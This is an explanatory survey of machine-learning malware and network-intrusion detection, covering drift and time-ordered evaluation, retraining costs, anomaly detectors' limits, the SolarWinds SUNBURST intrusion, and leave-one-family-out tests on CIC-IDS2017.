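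In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged when the files first arrived, but that at least five flagged a month or more later. This shows that new malicious files sometimes get past every product, but it doesn't show how often, because the researchers selected only files that the products had missed.

### Drift and the order of the files

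Malware keeps changing after a classifier's training data is collected, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called drift. *FARM* (2026) distinguishes drift between classes, as when new families appear, from drift within a class, as when developers revise a known family. One example of revision is the trojan SoumniBot in *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of over a million Android apps. SoumniBot garbles the file that describes an app to the phone. Some revisions are a direct response to detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and keep changing the code until nothing flags it.

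Researchers can accidentally hide drift by using the customary test, ten-fold cross-validation. It shuffles all the files and splits them into ten parts, then tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. If a family first appeared in March, some of its March files will almost certainly end up in training and others in the test, so the classifier recognises the test files as variants of files it was trained on. In real use, on the day the family appeared, the classifier would have had no examples of it to train on.

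In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how much this inflates scores. They tested two well-known detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious, close to the estimated share among Android apps in general. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns of function calls.

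In their view, a fair test has to meet three conditions. All training apps must be older than all test apps. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same period, since otherwise a classifier can score well just by telling old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

The scores here are F1, which combines precision P and detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R) and is 1 for a perfect detector. Under cross-validation, the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. Training them on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016 lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32. The share of malware in the data also affects F1. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even though the training apps were older than the test apps. A program that called every app malware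 would score 0.95 on such a test.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues compute a score f for each of N months and average neighbouring months:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

AUT stands for "area under time", and a detector that stayed perfect would score 1. Over two years, a neural network using Drebin's features scored 0.64, against Drebin's 0.58. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps dating up to the end of 2018. Over four years, the network lost its advantage, scoring 0.49 to Drebin's 0.50. Drebin averaged 0.75 in the first three months of the test and 0.14 in the last three, with partial recoveries in between.

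Putting files in time order requires knowing their dates, which are hard to establish. A Windows program records its compile time, but anyone can alter that field, and some build tools fill it with a meaningless value. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) found large disagreements between this timestamp and the date of first upload to VirusTotal, in both harmless and malicious files from EMBER2024. They also trained models to estimate the upload date, but none put the files in a useful order. Researchers therefore depend on the upload date, which shows only that a file existed by then. Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which antivirus vendors could see a file 100 days before it reached VirusTotal. A "future" test file may thus be as old as some training files, so even a careful test may understate drift.

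### How fast detectors decay now

Android is still the platform where classifiers do badly on newer apps. *Moirae* (2026) compares several detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% on 2017 apps to 61.50% on 2021 apps.

Windows malware seems to change more slowly than Android malware. Kan and colleagues trained boosted trees on three months of EMBER files from 2017 and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Much of the drop in performance came at the start of 2018, where the files were deliberately chosen to include more malware that is hard to detect, so some of the apparent drift comes from a change in the collection. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware is steadier because Windows has a longer development cycle than Android. The EMBER2024 classifier also did well on files up to 12 weeks newer than its training data.

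A more recent test found that a classifier's false-positive rate can rise well above its target in some months, a problem that these averages miss. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) trained boosted trees on three months of BODMAS, a timestamped collection of Windows files, and tested them on the following eleven. AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so the trees still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. But the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. At the higher rate, the organisation with 10,000 unfamiliar harmless files a day would get 62 false alarms a day instead of 10.

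Thresholds also transfer poorly between sources. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), a threshold set on one malware collection missed about half of the malware in another, although the detector still ranked samples well. The same detector showed no significant decline over nine months without retraining, but those months fall within the period its pretrained models already cover. A similar doubt applies to *Moirae*, which proposes a system of AI agents that judge apps without training on labelled examples. Its accuracy stays at about 87–92% through 2021, but if the underlying models learned from material written after 2021, the test does not meet the first of the three conditions for a fair test.

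### What retraining costs

The obvious remedy is to keep retraining. Microsoft was already updating most of its cloud models daily in 2018. Retraining tree-based models takes little computing, but someone has to label the new files, and Pendlebury and colleagues quote an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day by hand.

In their tests, Drebin's AUT over two years was 0.58 without updates. When they added the 1% of apps it was least certain about each month, 709 in all, AUT rose to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. At 80 apps a day, labelling the 709 would take about nine days and labelling the full set would take 900, longer than the two-year test. MaMaDroid gained about as much from the same 709 labels, but it started from 0.32 and never rose above 0.68 with the same mix of training data.

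Another way to save effort is to retrain only when the data has changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, fit a boundary around recent malware and track the ratio of files outside it to files inside, retraining when the ratio shifts. They tested four types of model on 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining on demand was much more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than retraining on a regular schedule, and it required training far fewer models. The method needs labels for retraining but not for deciding when to retrain.

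Retraining on a schedule does not always work either. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) evaluates classifiers that each distinguish one malware family from harmless files and are retrained regularly on two-month windows. Accuracy stayed near 98% for four families but dropped to 60% for wacatac in the middle of the year. None of the drift measures reliably predicted such drops across families, which is a reason for caution about retraining only when drift is detected.

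Benchmarks also leave out the delay in getting labels. The labels in EMBER2024 rest partly on scans made three months or more after a file appeared, yet the test period begins the day after the training period ends. A company that waited that long for labels would always be training on files at least three months old. Large vendors have faster sources, such as their own analysts, but even they have no labels when a new family first appears.

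### When the family itself is new

Overall scores mostly measure how well a classifier detects variants of known malware families. Twelve families account for 34% of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets. Only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files belong to the 75 families that Joyce and colleagues identified as absent from training.

They ran a separate test on those 2,709 files mixed with all the harmless ones. The area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.90 for the new families and more than 0.99 for the full test set. Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of malware, which made up half of the full set but less than 1% of the smaller one. The detector scored only 0.57 on the files that every antivirus product had missed, even though malware made up a larger share of that test, about 2%. Some of those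 files date from the same weeks as the training data, so their age cannot fully explain the low score.

Canale's figures are detection rates, so the base-rate problem does not affect them. Detection stayed at 97–99% for families in the training data but ranged from 70% to 96%, depending on the month, for families that appeared later. Most new families still share enough with old ones, such as packing methods or imported functions, for the trees to flag them. A leave-one-family-out test, which withholds a chosen family from training, also measures detection of new families, under more controlled conditions. An attacker who studies the detector can reduce detection more than ordinary drift does.

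These results suggest that a file classifier will catch most new copies of known malware, and many new families, if its operators keep its training data and threshold up to date. They give much less support to a single detection rate for "unknown malware", because that rate depends on how much of the malware comes from new families. During Canale's test, that share grew from 1.3% to 18% a month. If a detector caught 98% of the familiar malware and 70% of the new families in a month with an 18% share, its overall rate would be 93%, even though it missed almost a third of the malware from new families.

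## Detectors that learn what is normal

Anomaly detectors are meant to catch what classifiers trained on known attacks miss, from unfamiliar malware to a thief with a stolen password. They assume that attacks look different from normal activity, an assumption that *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) traces to Dorothy Denning's 1987 work. Denning's system kept a profile of each user's login frequency, password failures, session length and use of the machine. Current detectors use far more measurements but make the same assumption.

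### Two ways to score a record

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses each record into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the whole record from them. Training adjusts both halves until they rebuild ordinary records with as little error as possible. The few numbers in the middle cannot hold everything, so the network has to rely on regularities, such as several measurements rising together on a busy day. It rebuilds a record badly if the record breaks those regularities, and the size of the error is the anomaly score:

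score = Σ (x_i − r_i)²

where x_i is the i-th measurement in the record and r_i is its rebuilt value.

Suppose a machine usually sends about 200 MB a day over about 400 connections. Dividing each measurement by its usual value makes a typical day (1, 1). A very small autoencoder could keep only the average of the two numbers and rebuild both from it. One day the machine starts a new backup that sends 5 GB over a single connection. On another day, a thief copies 20 MB of documents on top of the normal traffic.

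| Day | Sent | Connections | Rebuilt as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 230 MB | 400 | 215 MB, 430 connections | 0.011 |
| Busy | 260 MB | 520 | 260 MB, 520 connections | 0 |
| New backup | 5,200 MB | 401 | 2,700 MB, 5,400 connections | 312 |
| Thief at work | 220 MB | 401 | 210 MB, 421 connections | 0.005 |

The backup scores very high, while the thief's day scores lower than an ordinary one. This small network would also miss a day with 5,200 MB over 10,400 connections, which would score zero because the ratio of megabytes to connections is the usual one. Larger networks with many measurements usually rebuild such extreme records poorly, but training does not guarantee this.

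An isolation forest looks for anomalies by splitting records into groups at random, not by rebuilding them. As *RIFT* (2026) describes the standard method, each tree starts from a random subsample of the records. The algorithm picks a measurement at random, picks a random value between the smallest and largest in the group, and splits the group there. It keeps splitting until every record is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. A record far from the others is isolated after a few splits. *Combining outlier analysis algorithms to identify new physics at the LHC* (2020), which applies the method to particle collisions, gives an example in which it took four splits to isolate an anomalous point and thirteen to isolate an ordinary one.

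The score averages the number of cuts, h, over all the trees:

score = 2^(−h / c)

Here c is the expected number of cuts for a subsample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 records. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, and ordinary records score around 0.5 or below.

Suppose volume is the only measurement, and the subsample holds the 5,200 MB backup day and 255 ordinary days ranging from 110 to 290 MB. The first cut falls between 110 and 5,200 MB. In 96% of trees it lands above 290 MB and isolates the backup, which scores about 0.93. A thief's day of 220 MB has ordinary days close on either side, so isolating it takes at least eleven cuts and it scores below 0.5.

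*Hybrid Isolation Forest* (2017), which applies isolation forest to intrusion detection, notes that the method has only two settings, the number of trees and the size of the subsamples. The method can also work on a batch that contains attacks, as long as they are few. But if malware made hundreds of machines behave in the same odd way, their records would sit close together and take more cuts to separate.

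### Unusual and malicious

Both methods miss the thief and flag the harmless backup because they assume that malicious activity is unusual and that unusual activity is malicious. Over 250 working days, the thief would take 5,000 MB, as much as the backup sent in one day.

Moving the threshold does not help much. Say the machine's daily volume averages 200 MB with a standard deviation of 30, and the detector raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average, or 290 MB. It would raise a false alert on about 0.13% of ordinary days and catch the thief on about 1% of the days when the theft adds 20 MB. Lowering the threshold to 220 MB would catch the thief on half of those days, but a quarter of ordinary days would also raise an alert.

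The backup is easier to deal with, since an analyst can mark it as harmless and retrain the detector. But the analyst has to investigate it first, because a thief who copied 5 GB in one night would leave much the same record. Retraining also carries a version of the risk that Axelsson raised, since a detector retrained after the thief had started would treat days of 220 MB as normal.

### Sommer and Paxson's argument

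Researchers had published dozens of anomaly detectors for networks by 2010, but Sommer and Paxson found hardly any learned detectors in real use. Operators instead ran Snort, a program that matches traffic against written rules. Sommer and Paxson set out to explain why machine learning was so rarely used for this task when it worked so well in other fields.

Sommer and Paxson's main premise is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. Character recognition, translation, product recommendations and spam filtering all have examples of each kind of thing they must tell apart. An anomaly detector has examples of only one kind and treats everything else as the opposite, which they call the closed-world assumption. They accept that anomaly detection can work if the model of normal is very precise or if mistakes do little harm. The success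 of file classifiers with new malware families fits this premise, since it depends largely on what those families share with old ones.

Mistakes do more harm in security than in product recommendation, where a poor suggestion wastes only a moment of a shopper's time. A company may lose its data if a detector misses an attack, and analysts must spend time on each false alarm, of which there will inevitably be many because attacks are rare.

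An anomaly score also doesn't identify the cause of the anomaly. In the example, the score of 312 shows only that the usual relation between volume and connections broke down. The analyst has to find out that someone installed a backup program, which may require calling the machine's owner. But a classifier's alert often includes the name of a malware family, which gives the analyst some idea of what to check.

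Normal traffic is hard to characterise. In a 1989 recording of Ethernet traffic that Leland and colleagues analysed and Sommer and Paxson reproduce, packet counts are about as bursty per 100 seconds as per hundredth of a second. This matters because the obvious way to catch the slow thief is to average over many days. If days were independent, the standard deviation of an n-day average would be 30 / √n MB, and the extra 20 MB would reach three standard deviations after 21 days. In traffic this bursty, the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to n^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, instead of 1/n. With β at 0.4, the same 20 MB would need about 1,850 days, or five years. The recording does not cover periods as long as a day, so an organisation would have to measure how its own daily totals behave. But the calculation shows that the detector's chances depend heavily on how normal traffic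 varies, regardless of who the attacker is.

The last difficulty is testing. Few organisations share real traffic because it contains private communications. In 2010, researchers relied heavily on two related public datasets that were about ten years old and came from a simulated network. Newer datasets exist, but an anomaly detector has to learn what is normal on each network where it runs, so one that does well on a public dataset may do badly on a real network.

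Anomaly detection may still work despite these objections, but its success depends on how precisely one can model normal activity and how serious the consequences of each mistake are. Researchers have mainly responded by trying to model normal activity more precisely or to make mistakes less harmful.

### Making normal easier to model

Sommer and Paxson recommend a narrower target than any odd traffic. Some activity varies so little that a departure from it is a useful warning sign, such as a mail server opening a command prompt. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) suggests another example, a single machine logging in to several others under different accounts, which seldom happens in normal business. But the defender must guess in advance where an attack will show, so this approach gives up part of anomaly detection's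 original appeal, which was finding new attacks without knowing their form.

The use of separate profiles for each user or machine goes back to Denning. With separate profiles, an accountant's unusually large upload stands out even if a video editor uploads that much every day. But more profiles also create more chances for false alarms. If 10,000 machines each had an alarm threshold three standard deviations above their average daily traffic volume, there would be about 13 false alarms a day even if every machine's traffic followed a perfect bell curve. With 50 such measurements per machine, there would be nearly 700. A new employee also has no history to compare with.

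Combining weak signals is probably the most useful response. On its own, an extra 20 MB of data means nothing, and neither does a sign-in from a new network or a newly registered phone. All three on one account in one week would justify calling its owner. Someone has to collect the separate records and link them to the same person. This approach fails if the thief works from the owner's computer and the extra 20 MB is the only sign.

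### SUNBURST

The attack that came with an official SolarWinds update in 2020 involved almost all of these difficulties. SolarWinds sells Orion, software that administrators use to monitor their networks. According to SolarWinds, the intruders were in its systems for at least nine months before they made a trial run at altering Orion in October 2019. The company's earlier account, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, had put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019.

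From 20 February 2020, a hidden program on the machines that compile SolarWinds's Orion software inserted a backdoor into each new build. The attackers did not change the stored source code, so a programmer reviewing it would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the finished files, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them.

The backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, ran inside Orion's process. It did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days, so a week-long trial of the update before approval would have shown Orion working as usual. It then checked for security tools and stayed inactive while certain ones were running. It disguised its messages as Orion's usage reports and stored its findings in Orion's configuration files. Orion normally communicates with much of a network, which helped the backdoor's activity blend in.

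SolarWinds estimates that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 customers through it. On these customers' machines they installed Cobalt Strike, the attack-simulation tool that also appeared in the 2023 ransomware case. Microsoft found that they prepared a different copy for every machine, with its own file name, folder and control server, so a signature taken from one copy would not match the next. They also had an unrelated Windows process start it, so finding Cobalt Strike would not lead investigators back to Orion. When they logged in from outside, they mostly used internet addresses in the victim's country, and they gave their servers names copied from the victim's machines.

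In late May 2020, the US Department of Justice noticed a server with a trial copy of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system on the internet, WIRED reported three years later. The department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft. Investigators suspected that someone had broken in through a flaw in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers looked for one and found none. The inquiry with SolarWinds lapsed in July, and the department bought Orion in August. At about the same time, the security firm Volexity traced a break-in at a think tank to the think tank's Orion server and suspected a backdoor, but closed its investigation without finding it.

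Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a third near miss, on the company's own network. An Orion server contacted the attackers' domain on 29 September and downloaded a further program six days later. The company's endpoint software blocked the program because of its behaviour, which protected the company. Staff isolated the server and told SolarWinds, but they believed it was a one-off incident, and the backdoor remained undiscovered elsewhere. This is the company's account of its own product, and the program it blocked, Cobalt Strike, was the most familiar part of the attack.

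An alert about a newly registered phone finally exposed the SolarWinds campaign. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told Congress that FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, received the alert in late November 2020, after an employee's account registered a second phone for login codes. Such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out, but staff followed it up and learned that the employee had not registered one. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation, and when other leads ran out they took the whole Orion platform apart and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, almost nine months after SolarWinds signed the first tainted update that FireEye lists and nearly two years after the intruders entered SolarWinds.

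By early October, three organisations had noticed an anomaly, but none could explain it. This strongly supports Sommer and Paxson's point about explanation, and it counts against the idea that more sensitive detectors would have solved the problem. The telephone alert was no more alarming than the others. It helped uncover the attack because asking one employee could settle whether it was harmless, whereas an odd connection from a monitoring server had many possible innocent causes.

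Pooling evidence between organisations might have helped, and Mandia urged Congress to set up a confidential way to share it. Unit 42 later searched its customers' records and found requests for the attackers' domain from April to November, peaking in July. But comparing one Orion server with others could mislead. Most of the affected machines that Microsoft examined had contacted the domain and done little else, so a detector trained on them could have learned that Orion servers normally contact it. Comparing the software with its previous version would have revealed more.

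### Valid accounts and built-in tools

FireEye reports that the SUNBURST attackers routinely removed their backdoors once they had legitimate remote access, and used different accounts to move between machines than to get in. They sometimes replaced a genuine program with their own, ran it, and put the original back. Microsoft reports that they turned off event logging with auditpol, a tool that comes with Windows, before long sessions of manual work and turned it back on afterwards. A detector that reads those logs would have no records to score for that period, but the gap could be a signal if the detector also counts how many records each machine normally sends.

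Intruders who work this way stay hidden for a long time. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before anyone noticed was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Google Cloud. For espionage the median was 122 days, in which the thief in the example would have taken about 2.4 GB. Mandiant links the overall rise to intruders who settle in network edge devices that lack standard telemetry, so the use of accounts and built-in tools is only part of the reason. The gap between 14 and 122 days is also partly due to criminals who reveal themselves, as ransomware gangs must do to get paid. The figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

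SecurityWeek reports that 32% of the intrusions began with an exploit and another 10% with an earlier compromise. Including the 9% that began with stolen credentials, nearly a fifth of the intrusions started with access that someone had already gained. An anomaly detector installed after an intruder has gained access may count the intruder's visits as normal activity.

The clearest example is the North Korean IT worker, who gets a remote job under a false identity and receives a genuine account and often a company laptop. The median for these cases was also 122 days. Every login to the account is the intruder's, so the detector has no earlier, honest behavior to compare with the worker's. Comparing the worker with colleagues in similar jobs might reveal odd hours or unusual downloads, but someone who does the assigned work during office hours will look much like the rest of the team. Identity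 checks during hiring have a better chance of catching the worker than any detector that starts on the first day of work.

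## Tests on kinds of attack the detector has never seen

Testing a detector on a new kind of attack is hard because the attack is no longer new by the time someone has collected and labelled its traffic. The usual workaround is the leave-one-family-out test, in which researchers train a detector without one known family of attacks, then count how much of that family it flags.

Zaro ran the most thorough recent test of this kind on network traffic. Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered copies of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and to check with a few held-out families whether the copies were a fair substitute. The copies were a poor substitute, and Zaro made the mismatch the subject of the study.

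### Six families, four detectors

The traffic comes from CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used datasets for testing intrusion detectors. Its makers ran simulated attacks alongside harmless activity from 3 to 7 July 2017, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). Each record is a flow, a summary of one connection that gives packet counts, sizes and timing but not the content. Zaro used a corrected release and removed another 384,774 flows, nearly all exact duplicates, which left about 1.7 million. Zaro also deleted addresses, port numbers and timestamps so that a detector could not memorise which machine had launched the attacks.

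Two of the four detectors are tree-based, a random forest and XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees). The other two are neural networks. One is a small convolutional network (CNN), which passes filters along the list of measurements. The other is a transformer, the design behind language models, adapted to tables. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that 1% of 20,000 harmless flows would raise an alarm, and repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed the choice of flows and the models' starting points.

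All four detectors flagged at least 99.9% of attack flows from families in the training data. Zaro calls these figures a ceiling because a random split puts near-identical flows from one attack session into both training and testing. When Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier flows and tested them on later ones, they still caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of attack flows, and false alarms rose from 1% to about 1.5%.

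The detectors did far worse on attack families left out of their training. The table shows the share of each left-out family that they flagged, averaged over the five seeds. It also includes two anomaly detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, which trained only on harmless flows.

| Family left out | Random forest | XGBoost | CNN | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
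| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Distributed DoS (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

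All four supervised detectors caught every DDoS flow, probably because ordinary DoS attacks were still in the training data and the two are similar in volume and timing. But when DoS was left out of training and DDoS was kept in, the neural networks missed about 96% of the DoS flows. Port scans, in which an attacker tries one port after another to see which ones respond, mostly evaded every detector except the isolation forest and, on some runs, the random forest.

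The averages hide large differences between runs. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and about a quarter with the other three. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. An organisation that trained such a detector only once could not know which version it had. The botnet and web-attack results also rest on only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, so Zaro draws no conclusions from them. Leaving them out changes the averages to 76.0%, 53.0%, 27.5% and 28.2%, which improves XGBoost's result, but the neural networks still perform poorly.

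Neither anomaly detector flagged any password-guessing flows, though anomaly detectors might have been expected to do better here because every attack is new to them. At a 1% false-positive rate, a flow must be more unusual than 99% of harmless traffic to raise an alert. Harmless traffic contains plenty of oddities, and password-guessing flows are evidently not unusual enough to stand out from it.

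Zaro repeated the main experiment with three of the detectors and three seeds on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a later collection made in a similar way. On average, the random forest caught 83.3% of flows from unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and the CNN 28.5%. The tree-based detectors again did poorly on port scans and web attacks, but XGBoost caught all of the unseen password guessing, up from 4% in the main experiment. The overall pattern was similar in the two collections, but the figure for any one family depends heavily on how that attack was staged.

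### When a high AUROC hides a miss

XGBoost flagged only 10% of unseen port scans, despite a high AUROC of 0.949. At Zaro's threshold, the detector flags a flow only if it scores higher than 99% of harmless flows. If every port scan scored above 95% of harmless flows and below the other 5%, the AUROC would be 0.95, but the detector would flag none of the scans.

The results were similar throughout the study. Across the six attack families left out of training, XGBoost had a slightly higher average AUROC than the random forest (0.966 against 0.963) but caught about half as much of the attack traffic. The autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.959 on DDoS but flagged 0.6% of the DDoS traffic.

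Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found the same effect in a program that searches source code for vulnerabilities. Its AUROC was almost the same as that of a much simpler linear classifier (0.984 against 0.986), but at a false-positive rate of 2.9% it caught 81.8% of the vulnerable code and the linear classifier caught 96.3%. They suggest calculating AUROC only up to a tolerable false-positive rate.

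Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is lenient, because the organisation with 10 million events a day would need a rate roughly a thousand times lower for half of its alerts to be real. A stricter threshold would lower the rate but can never catch more attacks, so the percentages in the table are upper limits for a detector working at that scale.

### Small changes to old attacks

The altered copies in Zaro's original plan imitate an attacker who adjusts a known attack until it evades the detector. Zaro assumed that the attacker controls 42 of the 82 measurements, mainly the number, size and timing of packets the attacker's machine sends. The attacker does not control the server's replies. At the largest change Zaro considered realistic, a typical measurement could grow or shrink by a factor of about 1.9.

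Zaro then used several search procedures to look for the combination of changes that lowered the detector's score most. In the worst case, the random forest and XGBoost still flagged 99.7% of the altered attacks, the transformer 94.6% and the CNN 90.9%. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro also solved the search exactly on a sample of flows and found that no permitted change would have hidden the attack in at least 99.8% of those flows.

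A detector can catch altered versions of known attacks and still miss most new families. Suppose a hypothetical detector has a single rule based on packet rate. The floods in its training data run at 5,000 packets a second, harmless traffic stays under 300, and training has set the dividing line at 1,500. An attacker who slows a flood by a factor of 1.9 still sends about 2,600 packets a second, so the detector flags it. A connection used to guess passwords might send 20, so the detector treats it as harmless even if the attacker has disguised nothing. The training data had no examples of password guessing, so the detector never learned to separate guessed logins from real ones.

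So the robustness score covers only attacks similar to those the detector already knows. As an estimate of how many new attacks a detector would catch, it is too high by 24 points for the random forest and by 72 for the transformer. It also doesn't reliably show which detector is better. The random forest and XGBoost tie on robustness, but one catches nearly twice as much of the missing families as the other. The transformer is more robust than the CNN but catches slightly less. Almost the only pattern common to both scores is that the trees did better than the neural networks, and with only four detectors even that is weak evidence.

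It is less clear why the trees withstood alteration so well. Zaro's untested explanation is that many of their rules use the server's replies, which the attacker in this test could not change. The scores are also a limited guide to evasion in practice, because real attackers are not confined to the 42 listed measurements.

### Which new families get through

Zaro's averages are lower than those in some earlier work. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) held out each of nine attack classes in turn from another laboratory collection, UNSW-NB15. A random forest caught 80.7% of the missing class on average and a neural network 85.5%, with false-positive rates below 1%. Both caught nearly all of the worms and backdoors, but the random forest caught only 15% of fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random or malformed input to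 find flaws, and the neural network only 20%.

Part of the explanation may be that the classes in UNSW-NB15 overlap. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026), classifiers trained to identify attack types in the same dataset mistook many denial-of-service and shellcode flows for exploits. If two classes are that hard to tell apart, removing one from the training data leaves similar flows from the other, which makes the test easier.

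Sarhan and colleagues also tried a second description of the same traffic, consisting of 43 measurements in the format that network routers commonly export. The random forest's detection of unseen fuzzers rose from 15% to 51%, but its detection of unseen exploits fell from 94% to 59%. Which attack family a detector misses therefore depends partly on what the network sensor records, so a buyer cannot predict it from the type of attack alone.

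Sarhan and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to distance, since the classes with low detection rates tended to be those whose measurements differed most from the rest of the data. Their results fit this explanation only loosely, because the neural network caught 96% of the attacks in Generic, the class with the largest distance. The distance measure also compares the training data with and without the missing class, so a large class shifts it more than a small one, and Generic makes up about two thirds of the attack records. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* reports a different pattern from its own leave-one-out test, in which results worsened most for the attack family that was hardest to separate from harmless traffic.

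Zaro's table has examples of two reasons a classifier can miss a new attack family. The isolation forest caught 61% of port scans, which indicates that they differ from harmless traffic, but XGBoost had learned nothing that made them look like an attack. Password guessing resembles ordinary logins, and the isolation forest caught none of it. Collecting more harmless traffic would help mainly with the first problem.

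*A False Sense of Security?* (2022) ran a similar test on three machine-learning detectors designed for factories and power plants. The detectors were largely unable to find attacks left out of their training, and training on a single attack rarely helped with any other. The paper concludes that, despite their promises, the three behave more like signature systems than anomaly detectors. Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026), in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, also find that near-perfect results lose much of their value against unseen attacks. They attribute this partly to how the field evaluates its detectors, and propose seven criteria for doing it better.

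### Training methods designed for unseen classes

If ordinary classifiers learn only the attacks in their training data, a different way of training might do better. The simplest is to have the detector also flag traffic it is unsure about. Zaro retrained the tree-based detectors to predict the family of each flow, and raised an alert when the top prediction was either an attack family or "harmless" with low confidence. On families left out of training, XGBoost improved from 40.2% to 52.7%, but the random forest fell from 76.2% to 67.0%.

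Wilkie and colleagues propose a neural network that maps each flow to a point on a sphere. Training pulls harmless flows together and pushes known attacks to the opposite side. Only harmless flows serve as reference points, so the known attacks help the network learn what normal traffic looks like, but the method does not require future attacks to resemble them. A flow's score is its distance from the centre of the harmless cluster.

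The test used another corrected version of the 2017 traffic, with two classes held out: Heartbleed, a flaw that leaks memory, and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web form. The method's average AUROC on the two was 0.997, against 0.936 for the best existing anomaly detector. An ordinary neural network scored 0.07 on Heartbleed, meaning it ranked those flows as safer than almost all harmless traffic.

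That is a clear improvement, but the test is narrow. Other web attacks stayed in the training data, and the ordinary neural network scored 0.996 on SQL injection without any special method. Heartbleed had only 11 flows left after cleaning, so few that Zaro excluded it. An existing anomaly detector also beat the new method on Heartbleed.

Wilkie and colleagues report the false-positive rate at which the detector catches 95% of a class, rather than setting a working threshold. That rate averaged 0.5% for the two unseen classes. In practice nobody could choose a threshold this way, because it requires examples of the attack. Even with that advantage, a 0.5% rate on 10 million events a day would produce 50,000 false alarms. In a separate run, they measured each point's position on a scale from 0 (the centre of the harmless cluster) to 2 (the opposite side). Known attacks averaged 1.92, harmless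 flows 0.004 and unseen attacks 0.043. The unseen attacks were therefore much closer to harmless traffic than to known attacks, which leaves little room for a threshold between unseen attacks and harmless traffic.

Pretrained models are another option, since they need few labelled examples. In *Jev-IDS*, a detector called JEV caught 62% of novel attack types with no examples, and between 72% and 75% once it had examples of other attacks. The Gemini language model caught 69% with no examples and barely improved with them. Neither caught more than about a quarter of novel attempts to gain access to a machine from outside. One detector in the comparison caught every novel attack, but four in ten of its alerts were false.

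### Errors in the benchmark data

Many papers on network detection use the CIC-IDS2017 traffic or its 2018 successor, so mistakes in those collections affect a large part of the evidence. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists faults that users have reported, including duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and outdated attack tools. Several of these faults come from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned the raw packets into flow records. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) describes a timing flaw that made the program end connections at the wrong moment, so some records don't match the connections that took place.

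When Campos split the original 2017 data at random, classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.997, in line with published results. Campos then held out whole campaigns to keep near-copies of the test flows out of training, for example by training on several denial-of-service tools and testing on another. The best F1 fell to 0.596. When Campos ran the same test on a corrected version of the data, the best F1 was 0.949.

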